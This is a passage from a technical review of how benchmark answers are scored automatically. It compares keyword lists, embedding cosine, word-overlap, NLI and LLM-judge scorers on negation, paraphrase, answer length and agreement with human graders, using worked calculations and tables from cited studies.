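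The weights raised the share of cases in which the paraphrase beat the negation from 77.25% to 81.93%, averaged over eight encoders, and lowered the correlation with human similarity ratings by about one point. On a harder test that mixes negations with antonyms, where guessing gives 33%, weights learned from only 200 examples of that test raised the average from about 59% to 74%, while weights learned from the simpler sentences added only 2.4 points. Like the repairs in the audit, the method works much better on the kind of text it was tuned on. Scores on the harder test also varied widely by encoder. The plain cosine from all-mpnet-base-v2, which SemScore uses, scored about 32%, and the best of the larger encoders scored about 82%.

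In *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations*, Truong, Verspoor and colleagues (2025) instead retrained the sentence encoder all-mpnet-base-v2. They had a language model write four negated and two hedged versions of each of 31,000 sentences. They then trained the encoder to place the hedged versions near the original and the negated ones far from it. The table gives the cosine similarity between "Global warming is real." and three other sentences.

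| Sentence | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| A denial that calls global warming a hoax | 0.81 | 0.39 |
| A cautious statement that the evidence is too thin to say so | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| An emphatic agreement that leaves no room for doubt | 0.78 | 0.85 |

Before the training, the denial scored higher than the emphatic agreement. After it, the encoder's score rose from 8.10% to 40.56% on NevIR, a search test in which two questions differ only by a negation and each has its own right document. The original score was below the 25% expected from guessing, probably because the encoder tended to pick the same document for both questions, which always gets one wrong. The average over 56 general tests fell from 58.79 to 57.14, with a larger drop in search, from 43.10 to 35.75.

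This training is unlikely to help with weakened obligations, although Frias mentions it in that context. It treats "I will probably go to school" as a match for "I will go to school", so it doesn't teach the encoder to separate "should" from "must". A benchmark on rules or duties would need training pairs that mark the hedged version as wrong.

Hoche and colleagues' training method comes closest to what a grader needs. Their encoder reads the question together with the answer. It trains on sets of three answers to the same question, two right and one wrong, and learns to place the right ones closer to each other than to the wrong one. Since the wrong answer shares the topic and often the sentence structure, the encoder can't succeed by recognising the subject. They measured how well disagreement among 20 sampled answers predicted that a model's main answer was wrong. The average AUROC was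 0.679 for the untrained encoder, 0.705 after training with wrong answers from other questions, and 0.759 after training with wrong answers to the same question. Removing the question from the input lowered the last figure to 0.742.

That tests whether a model's answers agree with one another, so it is only indirect evidence about grading against a reference. The method's training data also came from short factual questions, and an LLM judge decided which answers were right, so the data includes any mistakes the judge made.

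## Paraphrase and answer length

A correct answer can use different words from the expert's reference answer, or be much longer or shorter. Either difference can cause a false negative, and extra length can also cause false positives.

### How rewording costs keyword credit

Synonym groups recover some of the keyword credit that a right answer loses when its wording differs from the list, but they have to be very good. Suppose a question requires four ideas, and each synonym group covers a certain share of the correct ways to phrase its idea. If the wording of one idea doesn't affect the wording of the next, a completely right answer matches the groups at these rates:

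| Share of correct phrasings each group covers | All four groups matched | At least three matched |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 24% | 65% |
| 90% | 66% | 95% |
| 95% | 81% | 99% |

A pass mark of 0.80 requires an answer to match all four keyword groups. If each group covers 90% of phrasings, about a third of correct answers would still fail. Accepting three out of four would prevent most of these failures, but it would also pass an answer that gets one name or number wrong. The failures will probably be concentrated in particular models, because a model that writes "takes up more room" in one answer is likely to repeat it and lose credit on every question about density.

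Researchers have tested how rewording changes word overlap, BERTScore and sentence-embedding cosine, but apparently not how it changes a curated keyword score. The results for word overlap conflict. *A Critical Study of Automatic Evaluation in Sign Language Translation* (2025), which examines metrics for text translated from signing, found that paraphrasing strongly affected BLEU, ROUGE and chrF, a measure of shared character sequences, even though the paraphrasing prompt preserved the overall sentence structure. Scoring against several references reduced the problem. Benchmark designers can do the same by writing several reference answers and keeping the highest score, much as a synonym group accepts several wordings of a term.

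Arias-Duart, Martin-Torres and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Evaluation of Healthcare LLMs Beyond Question-Answering*, found the reverse for medical text. They used a language model to produce six rephrased versions of the outputs and scored each version. BLEU and ROUGE changed least, BERTScore and BLEURT (a neural network trained to score text) changed more, and an LLM judge changed most. The researchers suggest that words such as "diagnosis" and the names of medicines survive rewording, which would also help scoring against a curated list of medical terms. But many of their overlap scores were already so close to zero that rewording could hardly lower them. On their open-ended exam questions, the average BLEU scores of the 12 models ranged from 0.002 to 0.008, and ROUGE-1 from 0.030 to 0.126.

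### How rewording moves embedding similarity

Embedding similarity tolerates rewording much better than keyword matching does, though not completely. *Focus On Facts* (Adeola, 2026) tested F2LLM-v2-80M, a small general-purpose encoder, on texts with the same content in different styles. Their average cosine was 0.79. In 99.87% of tests, the encoder placed a restyled version closer to the original than it placed a text with different content. A benchmark with a fixed cut-off of 0.80, the default in LlamaIndex's grader, would still fail a restyled text with that average score.

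Adeola also used a language model to write two new versions of each of about 83,000 passages. One kept the facts but changed the style and length, and the other changed a single fact and kept almost every word. On 8,327 held-out passages, the average cosine with the original was 0.827 for the faithful rewrite and 0.992 for the altered copy. This shows that a faithful rewrite can lose a lot of similarity. It doesn't prove that the encoder missed the facts, because only the faithful version was substantially reworded, which is the confounder Frias identified.

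Length accounts for some of that loss. The faithful rewrites averaged 574 words, against 116 for the originals. The gap between the two cosines was 0.119 in the quarter of cases with the least expansion (less than about 3.6 times the original's length) and 0.217 in the quarter with the most (at least 6.7 times). About one rewrite in six also exceeded the encoder's limit of 1,024 tokens, so its embedding left out the ending.

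Other features of the writing affect embeddings too. *Measuring Embedding Sensitivity to Authorial Style in French* (2026) used 13 embedding models to sort texts from three collections, which included language-model rewritings, into three clusters. On average, 66% of the texts landed in a cluster where their own collection was the most common, a moderate separation that may partly reflect differences in subject. *IDEAlign* (Nam, Langlois and colleagues, 2025) compared 16 embedding models with teachers, who read three comments on the same student's work and picked the one whose idea differed most. The models often ranked the comments differently from the teachers. The researchers suspect that this was partly due to style and length, though they did not vary either one separately.

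An answer in another language is the extreme case of rewording. A list of German keywords can credit an English answer only for names, numbers and words the languages share. Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026), in *MÖVE*, a benchmark for German public administration, found that some small models often failed to write their summaries in German, and one wrote in German only 39.6% of the time. Across 39 models, the share of output in German had a rank correlation of 0.80 with BERTScore. Weak models probably both switch to other languages and summarise badly, so the correlation can't show how much the language alone lowered their scores. Designers who want to accept answers in several languages should write a reference in each.

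### Why a longer answer can only gain keywords

Adding text to an answer can never lower its keyword score unless the keyword list includes forbidden terms. Existing matches still count, and each new sentence may contain a term the answer was missing.

Suppose an irrelevant sentence has a 5% chance of containing a given keyword. The chance that it doesn't is 0.95, and the chance that none of n such sentences does is 0.95 multiplied by itself n times. The probability of at least one accidental match is therefore:

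P(match) = 1 − 0.95ⁿ

For 20 sentences, this is 64%. The last column of the table gives the chance that all three terms on a list appear by accident, assuming the terms appear independently.

| Irrelevant sentences | One given keyword appears | All three keywords appear |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 23% | 1% |
| 10 | 40% | 6% |
| 20 | 64% | 26% |
| 40 | 87% | 66% |

Requiring several terms protects well against accidental matches in short answers but poorly in long ones. The 5% figure is an illustration. The values in the last column are too low for text on the right subject because they assume that terms occur independently. A passage on crystals that mentions a lattice, for example, is more likely than other text to also mention hydrogen bonds.

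Word overlap behaves differently because most versions also penalize words that don't match. *Exploring Cross-Scenario Generality of Agentic Memory Systems* (2026) gives the example of a question whose reference answer is "Sweden". The answer "Sweden" has a token F1 of 1.00, while "The country is Sweden" has only 0.40 because three of its four words are missing from the reference. Keyword matching on "Sweden" alone would give both answers full marks.

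### Why padding lowers embedding similarity

A simple model shows how extra text can reduce a cosine. Treat an answer's embedding as the sum of a relevant part and some padding. The relevant part is a vector r of length 1 that points in the same direction as the reference. The padding is k times another vector u of length 1, at right angles to r because its content is unrelated. The dot product of r with the answer is 1, since the padding contributes nothing to it, and the answer's length is √(1 + k²). The cosine is therefore:

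cos = 1 / √(1 + k²)

With mean pooling, the padding ratio k is roughly the number of irrelevant words per relevant word. The cosine is 0.71 when k is 1 and 0.45 when k is 2, although the answer still contains all the correct content.

Padding is rarely orthogonal to the reference, because models usually pad with remarks on the same subject. If the padding has a cosine similarity of c with the reference, the formula becomes (1 + kc) / √(1 + 2kc + k²).

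| Padding ratio k | Unrelated padding (c = 0) | On-subject padding (c = 0.5) | High-floor encoder (c = 0.7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| 4 | 0.24 | 0.65 | 0.80 |

The last column describes an encoder with a noise floor like E5-large's. Padding seems to lower its scores only a little, but its scale is also narrower, and rescaling turns the 0.86 into 0.53.

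Real encoders are not linear. Each token's vector depends on the tokens around it, so padding changes the vectors of the relevant tokens as well as adding its own. Encoders may also learn during training to give more weight to a text's main point. In a very long answer, padding at the start can push the correct sentence past the encoder's length limit. The formula therefore indicates the direction of the effect, but designers have to measure its size.

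The cosine doesn't depend on the order of the texts, so the same dilution lowers the score of a one-word answer such as "Canberra" against a long reference. Adeola's results include a similar case. In a standard NLI dataset, a sentence may entail another that leaves out a detail, as a sentence about a person in an orange shirt reaching up entails "A person is reaching up". F2LLM-v2-80M gave entailment pairs an average cosine of only 0.52, compared with 0.30 for contradictory pairs.

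The simplest fix is to cut the reference down to the answer itself, or to keep both a short and a long reference and use the higher score. *SMILE* compares answers with a fuller synthetic sentence to handle the opposite mismatch, where a long answer is scored against a reference of "yes".

### Direct tests of embeddings against length

Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, varied length while keeping content the same. They cut 20,000 Reddit comments of at least 150 words to their first 10, 20, 40, 80 or 150 words and averaged the cosine similarity between different comments at each length. Because the paired comments were mostly unrelated, these averages serve as a noise floor for each length. From 10 to 150 words, the average rose from 0.904 to 0.968 with DeBERTa, which has no contrastive training, and from 0.452 to 0.612 with BGE-base,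 a contrastive encoder. With all-mpnet-base-v2, it stayed between 0.125 and 0.151.

This effect is the opposite of dilution, because longer texts looked more alike even when they were barely related. With DeBERTa or BGE, a floor measured on short answers would therefore be too low for long ones. The pattern also changed with the kind of text. On answers from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, BGE's average barely changed with length, and mpnet's fell as texts grew to about 40 words. Liu and Shu conclude that nobody can predict the direction of the bias without testing the encoder on the texts in question. They did not compare answers with references, so their figures don't show how much a right answer's score rises or falls with its length.

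*An Automated Length-Aware Quality Metric for Summarization* (2025) found no such effect in its own encoder. It correlated each of the 368 numbers in the embedding with a text's length relative to the original, using 4,410 examples. The correlations centred on zero, with a standard deviation of about 0.2, and the paper concluded that no single number could shift the cosine much. Many weak correlations could together have a larger effect, but it also found no strong pattern in the embeddings' main directions of variation. Its encoder may be less sensitive to length, as mpnet was on the Reddit comments.

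BERTScore responds to length more predictably, because surplus words lower its precision. In MÖVE, models whose summaries were longer relative to the references tended to have lower BERTScores, with a rank correlation of −0.37. GPT-OSS 120B ranked 29th of 39 models on BERTScore but 2nd on a measure of factual correctness. Mistral Large 3 ranked 16th on BERTScore but 1st on both factual correctness and SemScore, the sentence-embedding cosine, so the two embedding-based scores can rank the same verbose model very differently. Dalerci and colleagues found that the conflict between BERTScore and factual correctness occurred only among the six models whose summaries averaged more than three times the length of the references.

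### Response length in uncertainty research

The most detailed study of length and answer scoring is *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025). Uncertainty quantification methods try to predict from a model's behaviour whether its answer is wrong. To test them, researchers need to know which answers are right, and they usually rely on an automatic score. The study compared seven of these scores on answers from four models to questions from four datasets, using eight uncertainty methods.

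Answer length can distort an evaluation when it affects both the uncertainty method and the correctness score. One common method multiplies the probabilities the model gave each token of its answer and treats a low product as a sign of uncertainty. If every token has a probability of 0.9, the product is 0.59 for a five-token answer and 0.12 for a 20-token one, so longer answers look more uncertain. ROUGE-L F1, a word-overlap score, also tends to be lower for longer answers. A researcher who uses the two together will find that most of the uncertain answers are scored as wrong, even if length is the only link between the two measures.

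Santilli and colleagues tested answer length as an uncertainty method. Counting tokens or characters did about as well as more sophisticated methods when they graded answers with a word-overlap or embedding-based score, but it ranked last when they used an LLM judge.

They also proved that errors unrelated to the uncertainty method do less harm. Suppose a score makes only such errors, and 90% of the answers it marks right are right and 90% of those it marks wrong are wrong. A method with a true AUROC of 0.80 will then appear to have 0.74, and one with 0.70 will appear to have 0.66. Both figures are too low, but the better method still ranks first, whereas errors that vary with length can put the worse method first.

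To see which scores to trust, the researchers had four people grade each of 450 answers from one model against short references. An LLM judge and AlignScore, a trained model that checks whether one text supports another, agreed best with the human grades. ROUGE-L recall, with a score of 1.0 required to pass, came next. Unlike ROUGE-L F1, it ignores the length of the answer. Like a curated keyword score, it therefore doesn't penalize a correct answer for extra words, but it also gives full marks to a model that lists several wrong answers along with the right one.

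Sentence-embedding cosine did poorly because its agreement with human judgments depended heavily on the pass threshold. Earlier work had used 0.9, and the study also tried 0.4. The best threshold varied with the dataset and the length of the answers, so no single value worked for all the datasets. ROUGE-L F1 had the same problem. The study did not test a curated keyword list, and each of its questions had one short answer, so it provides little evidence about scoring explanations with several points.

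LLM judges were the least affected by length in that study, but it can still influence them. *An Empirical Study of Evaluating Long-form Question Answering* (2025) sorted answers into five groups by length and found that GPT-4 and Gemini 2.0 were less likely to give low scores to longer answers, while human graders were not. In *Semantic Needles in Document Haystacks*, Aksoy, Sabrio and colleagues (2026) also found that similarity scores from seven language models rose with document length when the documents being compared differed in a single sentence.

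### Remedies for length

A designer can tell models how long their answers should be. The study behind the Sweden example gave GPT-4o-mini the full conversation each time and changed only the answering prompt. On LoCoMo, a set of questions about long conversations, the average token F1 was 18.7% with one published prompt, 36.1% with another and 52.9% with a prompt asking for terse answers. The paper attributes the whole difference to verbosity. Because changing the prompt can move a score by 34 points, every model in a comparison has to receive the same one. A length limit also makes chance keyword matches less likely, with the probability falling from 64% at 20 irrelevant sentences to 23% at five in the earlier calculation. It doesn't remove the bias, because even the single brief sentence that Santilli and colleagues asked for was long compared with references of a few words.

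Extracting the final answer before scoring goes further. *Memory in the LLM Era* (2026), which also used LoCoMo, gives the example of a question whose reference answer is "7 May 2023".

| Answer | Correct? | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Caroline went to the LGBTQ support group on May 7, 2023. | Yes | 0.375 |
| 8 May 2023 | No | 0.667 |
| May 7, 2023 | Yes | 0.857 |

Cutting the full sentence down to the date raises the right answer's score above the wrong one's, though it stays below 1 because the program counts the comma as an extra token. The researchers applied the same simplification to the answers of six memory systems for chatbots. Token F1 rose by between 0.72 and 6.96 points, and the ranking changed, with MemTree overtaking MemoryOS and LightMem overtaking Mem0. Extraction removes the effect of length but not of wording, so the wrong date still gets two-thirds of the credit. The program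 may also extract the wrong part of an answer, and the method suits dates and names better than explanations.

For explanations, a program can compare the reference with each sentence of the answer and keep the best match. In the simplified model, the relevant sentence then has a cosine of 1 however much padding surrounds it. Qiu and colleagues found that sentence-by-sentence matching agreed better with people, which also favours this approach. But keeping only the best match has the same weakness as the keyword score. If 5% of irrelevant sentences exceed the threshold, an answer with 20 of them has a 64% chance of passing by accident. An answer can also pass if one sentence is right and another contradicts it.

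A keyword check can also be made stricter by requiring all the terms to appear in the same sentence. If each of three terms independently has a 5% chance of appearing in an irrelevant sentence, the chance that all three appear in the same one is 0.0125%, or about 0.25% over 20 sentences, compared with 26% when the terms can appear anywhere in those sentences. However, a right answer may spread its points over several sentences, so this rule suits terms that belong to one claim.

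MÖVE's measure of factual correctness splits both the answer and the reference into claims before comparing them. Its rank correlation with relative length was about zero. Dalerci and colleagues observed that the language model doing the splitting condensed verbose summaries into about as many claims as shorter ones, which filtered out the filler. This method takes more compute than cosine similarity, and it does not penalize wordiness, which is a drawback if the task asked for a short answer.

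Retraining the encoder is another option. Adeola trained F2LLM-v2-80M to place faithful rewrites closer to the original than copies with one altered fact, and the link between expansion and the gap in cosine almost disappeared. The average cosine of the faithful rewrites rose to 0.982, but the altered copy still scored higher than the faithful rewrite in about 71% of cases. On the NLI dataset, the average cosine of contradictory sentences rose from 0.30 to 0.80. The encoder had become less sensitive to length and style, but it also separated other texts less well.

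Finally, a researcher can adjust for length after scoring. An earlier study found that conservative Reddit users' comments had become more alike after ChatGPT's release, relative to liberal users' comments. When Liu and Shu replaced every comment with a random one of about the same length, they still got 81% of the reported difference. A researcher can run the same check on a benchmark by replacing each model's answers with random answers of matching length to other questions. If one model still scores higher than another, length explains at least part of its lead.

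Adding average word count to the statistical model, the usual way to control for length, reduced the Reddit difference from 0.0089 to 0.0024. Computing the cosines within five length bands and averaging the results also removed most of it. Subtracting the average embedding, the first step of whitening, worked less well. It left DeBERTa's average cosine high for 10-word and 150-word comments and close to zero for 40-word ones. In a separate experiment on short stories, subtracting the average and then rescaling every embedding to the same norm reversed a real effect with all three encoders.

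Using regression to remove the effect of length can also remove deserved credit, because length and correctness can be related. An explanation that covers all five required points is usually longer than one that covers two. The adjustment is safer if the designer fits the regression on human-graded answers, with both grade and length as predictors. The program then subtracts only the part of the score that varies with length among answers of the same grade.

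## Which score agrees better with human graders

Three kinds of test show whether a score measures correctness. The most direct compares the score's verdicts with those of trained graders on the same answers. The second checks whether better answers score higher than worse ones, so it needs no pass mark. The third changes something irrelevant, such as the tone of an answer, and checks that the score hardly changes. No published study appears to have run these tests on both a curated keyword list and a sentence-embedding cosine using the same human-graded answers. Researchers have mostly tested word overlap and BERTScore, so their results only partly apply to keyword lists and embedding cosines.

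### Factual questions

In 2023, Kamalloo and colleagues found that exact match and word overlap underestimated the accuracy of language models by more than 50%, according to *How Correct Is Your Answer?* (Yotkova, Kastreva and colleagues, 2026). The trained scorers available at the time also failed on free-form answers.

In *Revisiting NLI*, Balamurali and Cheng (2025) tested nine scorers on DIVER-QA, a new set of human-graded answers. Five models answered 600 questions, 120 from each of five sources, including trivia, Wikipedia passages and medical exams. Three people compared each of the 3,000 answers with the reference, and their majority vote set the grade. The graders were three computer science graduate students and two high-school students, and any two of them usually agreed on more than 95% of answers.

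The table shows six of the nine scorers. The last two columns are calculated from the published accuracy, F1 and Matthews correlation, which together imply that about 73% of the answers were right.

| Scorer | Accuracy | Matthews correlation | Right answers failed | Wrong answers passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L (word overlap) | 0.286 | 0.062 | 98% | under 1% |
| BERTScore | 0.488 | 0.245 | 67% | 9% |
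| BEM (a classifier trained to recognise equivalent answers) | 0.823 | 0.555 | 12% | 32% |
| LLM judge (GPT-4o) | 0.836 | 0.641 | 18% | 13% |
| NLI model | 0.836 | 0.654 | 19% | 10% |
| NLI model plus substring flag | 0.845 | 0.660 | 17% | 12% |

Failing every answer would give an accuracy of 27%, so ROUGE-L's accuracy of 28.6% means that almost every answer failed. This is largely because Balamurali and Cheng passed an answer only if it scored above 0.5, which a full sentence can rarely reach on word overlap with a reference of a word or two. A lower pass mark would have improved ROUGE-L's accuracy, though the size of the improvement can't be calculated from the table.

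The BERTScore row is doubtful. BLEURT, a neural network trained to score text, has exactly the same F1 and Matthews correlation, and its accuracy differs only in the fourth decimal (0.4877 against 0.4876). Balamurali and Cheng explain that cutting both scores at 0.5 led to identical verdicts. For that to happen, two differently built scores would have to agree on essentially all 3,000 answers while differing from the human graders on half of them. A mix-up in the code seems more likely, so the row could describe either metric. The paper also gives the NLI method's accuracy as 89.9% in its headline claim but 0.845 in its main results.

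The substring flag is the closest thing in this study to a keyword score. Like a keyword list with a single term, it is 1 if the answer contains the whole reference and 0 otherwise. A small statistical model, fitted on 5,000 separate questions, combines the flag with the NLI model's probability that the answer entails the reference. Adding the flag corrected some wrongly rejected answers but also let a few more wrong ones pass, raising accuracy by about one point overall. Balamurali and Cheng do not report how the flag performed alone.

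All of the best scorers in the table take the question as input, along with the two answers. One question asks whether Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality, and the reference is "yes". A model replied that both were American and so had the same nationality. A keyword search marks this reply wrong because it lacks the word "yes", and an embedding of "yes" alone carries almost no information about the two men. Among the medical questions, BERTScore's F1 was 0.030. A fuller reference sentence, like the ones SMILE uses, would partly fix this.

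Language model judges did not always agree well with human graders. When the researchers limited Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, to outputting only a 0 or a 1, its verdicts had almost no correlation with the human ones (Matthews correlation 0.004).

### Student answers

School exams provide answers that people graded for reasons other than testing metrics. *Reliability, validity, and diagnostic evidence for multi-model LLM short-answer scoring* (Zhao and Li, 2026) compares simple text scores with ratings from three language models on 996 answers from SciEntsBank, a public collection of science questions with official labels. Each model rated every answer three times. The paper's error counts imply that only about 250 answers were right.

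| Score | AUROC | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Answer length | 0.585 | 0.081 |
| TF-IDF cosine (overlap that gives rare words more weight) | 0.710 | 0.243 |
| Jaccard word overlap | 0.741 | 0.317 |
| Length and overlap measures combined | 0.756 | 0.313 |
| Language-model ratings | 0.872 to 0.909 | 0.487 to 0.584 |

Zhao and Li call the Jaccard score "keyword overlap", but it counts all the words in both texts, not just those on a curated list. The TF-IDF score is a cosine between word counts, not an embedding similarity, and the study had no neural embedding baseline.

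An AUROC of 0.741 for word overlap is far better than the DIVER-QA result suggests. The two studies are compatible because AUROC does not depend on the pass threshold that made ROUGE-L perform badly, and because students' short answers are probably closer in length to their references than a chatbot's replies are. Word overlap therefore contains information about correctness, but a benchmark can lose most of it by setting a bad threshold.

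The language models rated five aspects of each answer from 0 to 4. Two of these are whether the answer mentions the required concepts and whether it relates them correctly, which is the distinction that matters most for a keyword score. The table gives the correlation of each rating with the official right-or-wrong label.

| Model | Concepts present | Relations correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | 0.606 | 0.651 |
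| DeepSeek | 0.587 | 0.605 |
| Qianwen | 0.493 | 0.590 |

Relations tracked correctness more closely than concept mentions did for all three models, but the margin was modest because an answer that relates concepts correctly usually has to mention them. A language model can recognise a concept in unexpected words, so a literal keyword list would probably do worse than the scores in the middle column.

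The study has several limitations. Zhao and Li chose the thresholds for the kappa figures using the same answers they then scored, and they collected no new teacher ratings. The official labels count partly correct answers as wrong, which penalises any score that gives partial credit. SciEntsBank has been public since 2013, so the language models may have seen it in training.

The result was weaker for physics solutions than for short science answers. *Testing the Validity of Embedding-Based Similarity and Clustering for Handwritten Physics Solutions* found only a slight link between similar embeddings and similar marks. The link was strongest when a model described the equations and diagrams in words instead of transcribing them literally, but even then it was too weak for the embeddings to identify solutions that deserved the same mark.

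*From Small to Large* (2026) is a rare study that measured both word overlap and sentence-embedding cosine similarity on the same answers to medical questions, but it used an LLM judge instead of human graders. Answers that the judge passed contained 71% of the reference's words on average, and answers that it failed contained 20.8%. The average cosine, computed with the small encoder all-MiniLM-L6-v2, was 0.695 for passed answers and 0.284 for failed ones. Both averages differ clearly between the groups, but they don't show how much the groups' scores overlap. The researchers used the two scores to check the judge, so the comparison shows that the three methods broadly agree but doesn't show which is right when they differ.

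### Putting better answers above worse ones

A right-or-wrong label doesn't show how an answer is wrong. Yotkova and colleagues defined eight classes of answer and ordered them by quality. The table applies the classes to one of their examples, a request to name three cities in Europe, with "Paris, Rome and Madrid" as the reference and the three cities as keywords. The last column gives each class's average score on CAP, their own metric, across their whole dataset.

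| Class, from best to worst | Example | Keyword score | Average CAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Paris, Rome and Madrid | 3/3 | 0.99 |
| Equivalent | Rome, Madrid and the French capital | 2/3 | 0.85 |
| Alternative but correct | Oslo, Vienna and Lisbon | 0/3 | 0.37 |
| Correct with a true addition | Paris, Rome and Madrid, which are all capitals | 3/3 | 0.50 |
| Partial | Paris and Rome | 2/3 | 0.84 |
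| Correct with a false addition | Paris, Rome, Madrid and Cairo | 3/3 | 0.39 |
| Wrong | Cairo, Lima and Tokyo | 0/3 | 0.13 |
| Contradictory | Europe has no cities | 0/3 | 0.03 |

The first three classes tie for best. The keyword score mostly matches this ordering, but it gives zero to a fully correct alternative and full marks to the answer that includes Cairo. Better synonyms would fix the second row, but no list of three cities could fix the third.

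The dataset contains 8,827 questions with answers from three multiple-choice tests. A language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, wrote an answer to each question to fit an assigned class. People relabelled 1,638 of the answers, and their labels agreed with the assigned classes with a kappa of 0.779. Only one person labelled each of these answers, so the agreement between human graders is unknown.

Yotkova and colleagues then took pairs of answers from different classes and counted how often each metric scored the better answer strictly higher, which guessing would do 50% of the time.

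| Metric | All pairs | Equivalent above partial | True addition above false addition | Alternative above wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU (word overlap) | 51.6% | 36.5% | 34.8% | 36.8% |
| ROUGE-L (word overlap) | 55.4% | 23.2% | 27.7% | 35.7% |
| BERTScore | 56.2% | 51.9% | 30.9% | 57.2% |
| CAP | 77.7% | 59.7% | 69.5% | 73.2% |

BERTScore beat ROUGE-L by less than one point over all pairs, but did much better on comparisons that involve rewording. ROUGE-L scored a complete paraphrase above a partial answer in only 23% of cases, because a partial answer copies some of the reference's words. Ties may also explain some of the figures below 50%, since a paraphrase and a wrong answer can both have zero overlap with the reference, and a tie counts as a failure. BERTScore usually scored a false addition above a true one, so it does not guard against correct answers that add something untrue.

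CAP turns the question and each answer into a statement, so "Paris and Rome" becomes a sentence about cities in Europe. An NLI model then judges whether the answer's statement follows from the reference's, and the reverse. Each direction D earns the probability of entailment plus 0.3 times the probability of "neutral":

CAP = 0.85 × D(reference → answer) + 0.15 × D(answer → reference)

Suppose the NLI model is always certain. A paraphrase and the reference entail each other, so the paraphrase scores 1. The reference entails a partial answer but not the reverse, so the partial answer scores 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.3 = 0.90. A right answer with a true addition entails the reference but not the reverse, so it scores 0.85 × 0.3 + 0.15 = 0.41, which is too low. An alternative right answer is neutral in both directions and scores 0.30. The averages in the first table are close to these values, and CAP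 scored a right answer with a true addition above a partial answer only 16% of the time. A benchmark that used CAP would therefore penalise models for adding correct detail.

Yotkova and colleagues also gave 1,000 of the questions to GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen3-8B, and people sorted the replies into the eight classes. Of 2,997 labelled replies, 8% repeated the reference exactly and 64% were right in some other form, including the 19% that were right but different from the reference. Another 1% contained a false addition, and 0.6% contradicted the reference. On questions like these, a score must handle many more right answers in unexpected words than contradictions or false additions. The questions came from fairly easy tests and the prompt asked for concise answers, so harder subjects and longer answers could produce a different mix.

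The study supports CAP over BERTScore and word overlap, at least on short English answers, but it did not test sentence-embedding cosine.

### Ideas, advice and tone

Teachers' comments are a harder test, because two comments can make the same point without sharing any technical terms. Nam and colleagues had experts pick the odd one out of three comments, 640 times for students' mathematical reasoning and 458 times for feedback on essays. Each automatic method then predicted the experts' choices. The first two results columns give the distance between the predictions and those choices, where 0 is perfect agreement. The last two come from an earlier version of the paper and give the rank correlation between each method's ordering of pairs and the experts'.

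| Method | Distance, essays | Distance, maths | Correlation, essays | Correlation, maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.493 | 0.650 | | |
| BLEU (word overlap) | 0.449 | 0.650 | 0.373 | 0.360 |
| Sentence-BERT cosine | 0.489 | 0.652 | 0.195 | 0.012 |
| MiniLM-L6 cosine | 0.482 | 0.652 | 0.489 | 0.094 |
| LLM judge (GPT-4.1) | 0.374 | 0.541 | 0.618 | 0.683 |

By distance, the embeddings were no better than BLEU on either task, and on the maths comments both were at the level of guessing. But this measure puts embeddings at a disadvantage because of how the researchers turned similarities into predictions. Suppose comments A and B have a cosine of 0.9 and each has 0.7 with comment C. C is the odd one out, but the formula gives it a probability of 1 − (0.7 + 0.7)/(0.9 + 0.7 + 0.7) = 39%, compared with 30% each for A and B. The distance from an expert who chose C is then 0.61, barely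 better than the 0.65 for guessing. An encoder whose scores all fall in a narrow range will therefore do little better than guessing on this measure, even if it ranks the similarities perfectly.

Rank correlation avoids that problem, but its results are mixed. MiniLM beat BLEU on the essays but did much worse on the maths comments, while Sentence-BERT did worse on both. After one kind of post-processing, which reshapes the embedding space, half of the 16 encoders also beat BLEU by distance on the essays. Neither version supports a general claim that embeddings recognise shared ideas better than word overlap does. Experts were also far more consistent than any of the methods. When the researchers resampled the experts' choices, the resulting orderings correlated at 0.906 for essays and 0.812 for maths.

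*SEFORA* supports embeddings more clearly, since its best encoder correlated with human ratings at 0.67, far above word overlap. The ratings were the average of two graduate students' scores for 120 pairs of comments. The best language model correlated with that average at 0.813, while the two raters correlated with each other at 0.757. This doesn't show that the language model is better than a person, because an average of two ratings is more reliable than either one, and a perfect scorer would correlate with it at roughly 0.93. The encoder's 0.67 came from the best of several prompt wordings that the researchers tried on the same 120 pairs.

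A grader should ignore tone. Nam and colleagues took the two maths comments with the lowest average similarity and rewrote them in a more formal style without changing the content. The similarity scores of five embedding models rose by 17% to 82%, whereas GPT-4.1's score rose by 5% and Claude Sonnet 4's fell by 2%. Percentages exaggerate changes to a small starting value, and the researchers tested only this deliberately chosen case. Still, on a benchmark, a model that happens to write in the same register as the reference's author could gain similarity without being more correct. A keyword score would change only if the rewriting replaced a listed term.

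### Key concepts in radiology reports

Radiology research comes closest to directly comparing key-concept matching with embedding similarity. Researchers ask a model to write a report on a scan, compare it with a radiologist's report and have other radiologists count the errors. *RadSEM* (2026), which proposes its own metric, describes RadGraph F1 as a comparison of the entities and relations that a program extracts from the two reports. RadGraph F1 is therefore similar to matching against a keyword list that a program writes for each reference, except that it also considers how the terms are connected.

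*RadEval* (2025) compares metrics with radiologists' error counts. Across all the reports pooled together, RadGraph F1, ordinary BERTScore, BLEU and ROUGE had no statistically significant relationship with the number of clinically significant errors. CheXbert, which compares labels for a fixed set of findings, gave higher scores to reports with more errors. RadEval's own version of BERTScore, which uses an encoder trained on radiology text, did track the errors, so the choice of encoder mattered more than the choice between matching concepts and comparing embeddings.

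The ranking changed when the comparison covered only reports on the same scan. BERTScore and BLEU were then among the three best metrics for significant errors, along with GREEN, which uses a language model to find and explain errors. No metric tracked insignificant errors. This comparison is closer to what a benchmark does, because every model answers the same question. Pooling reports on different scans also mixes differences between scans with differences in report quality, and scans that need longer reports can skew a metric's scores.

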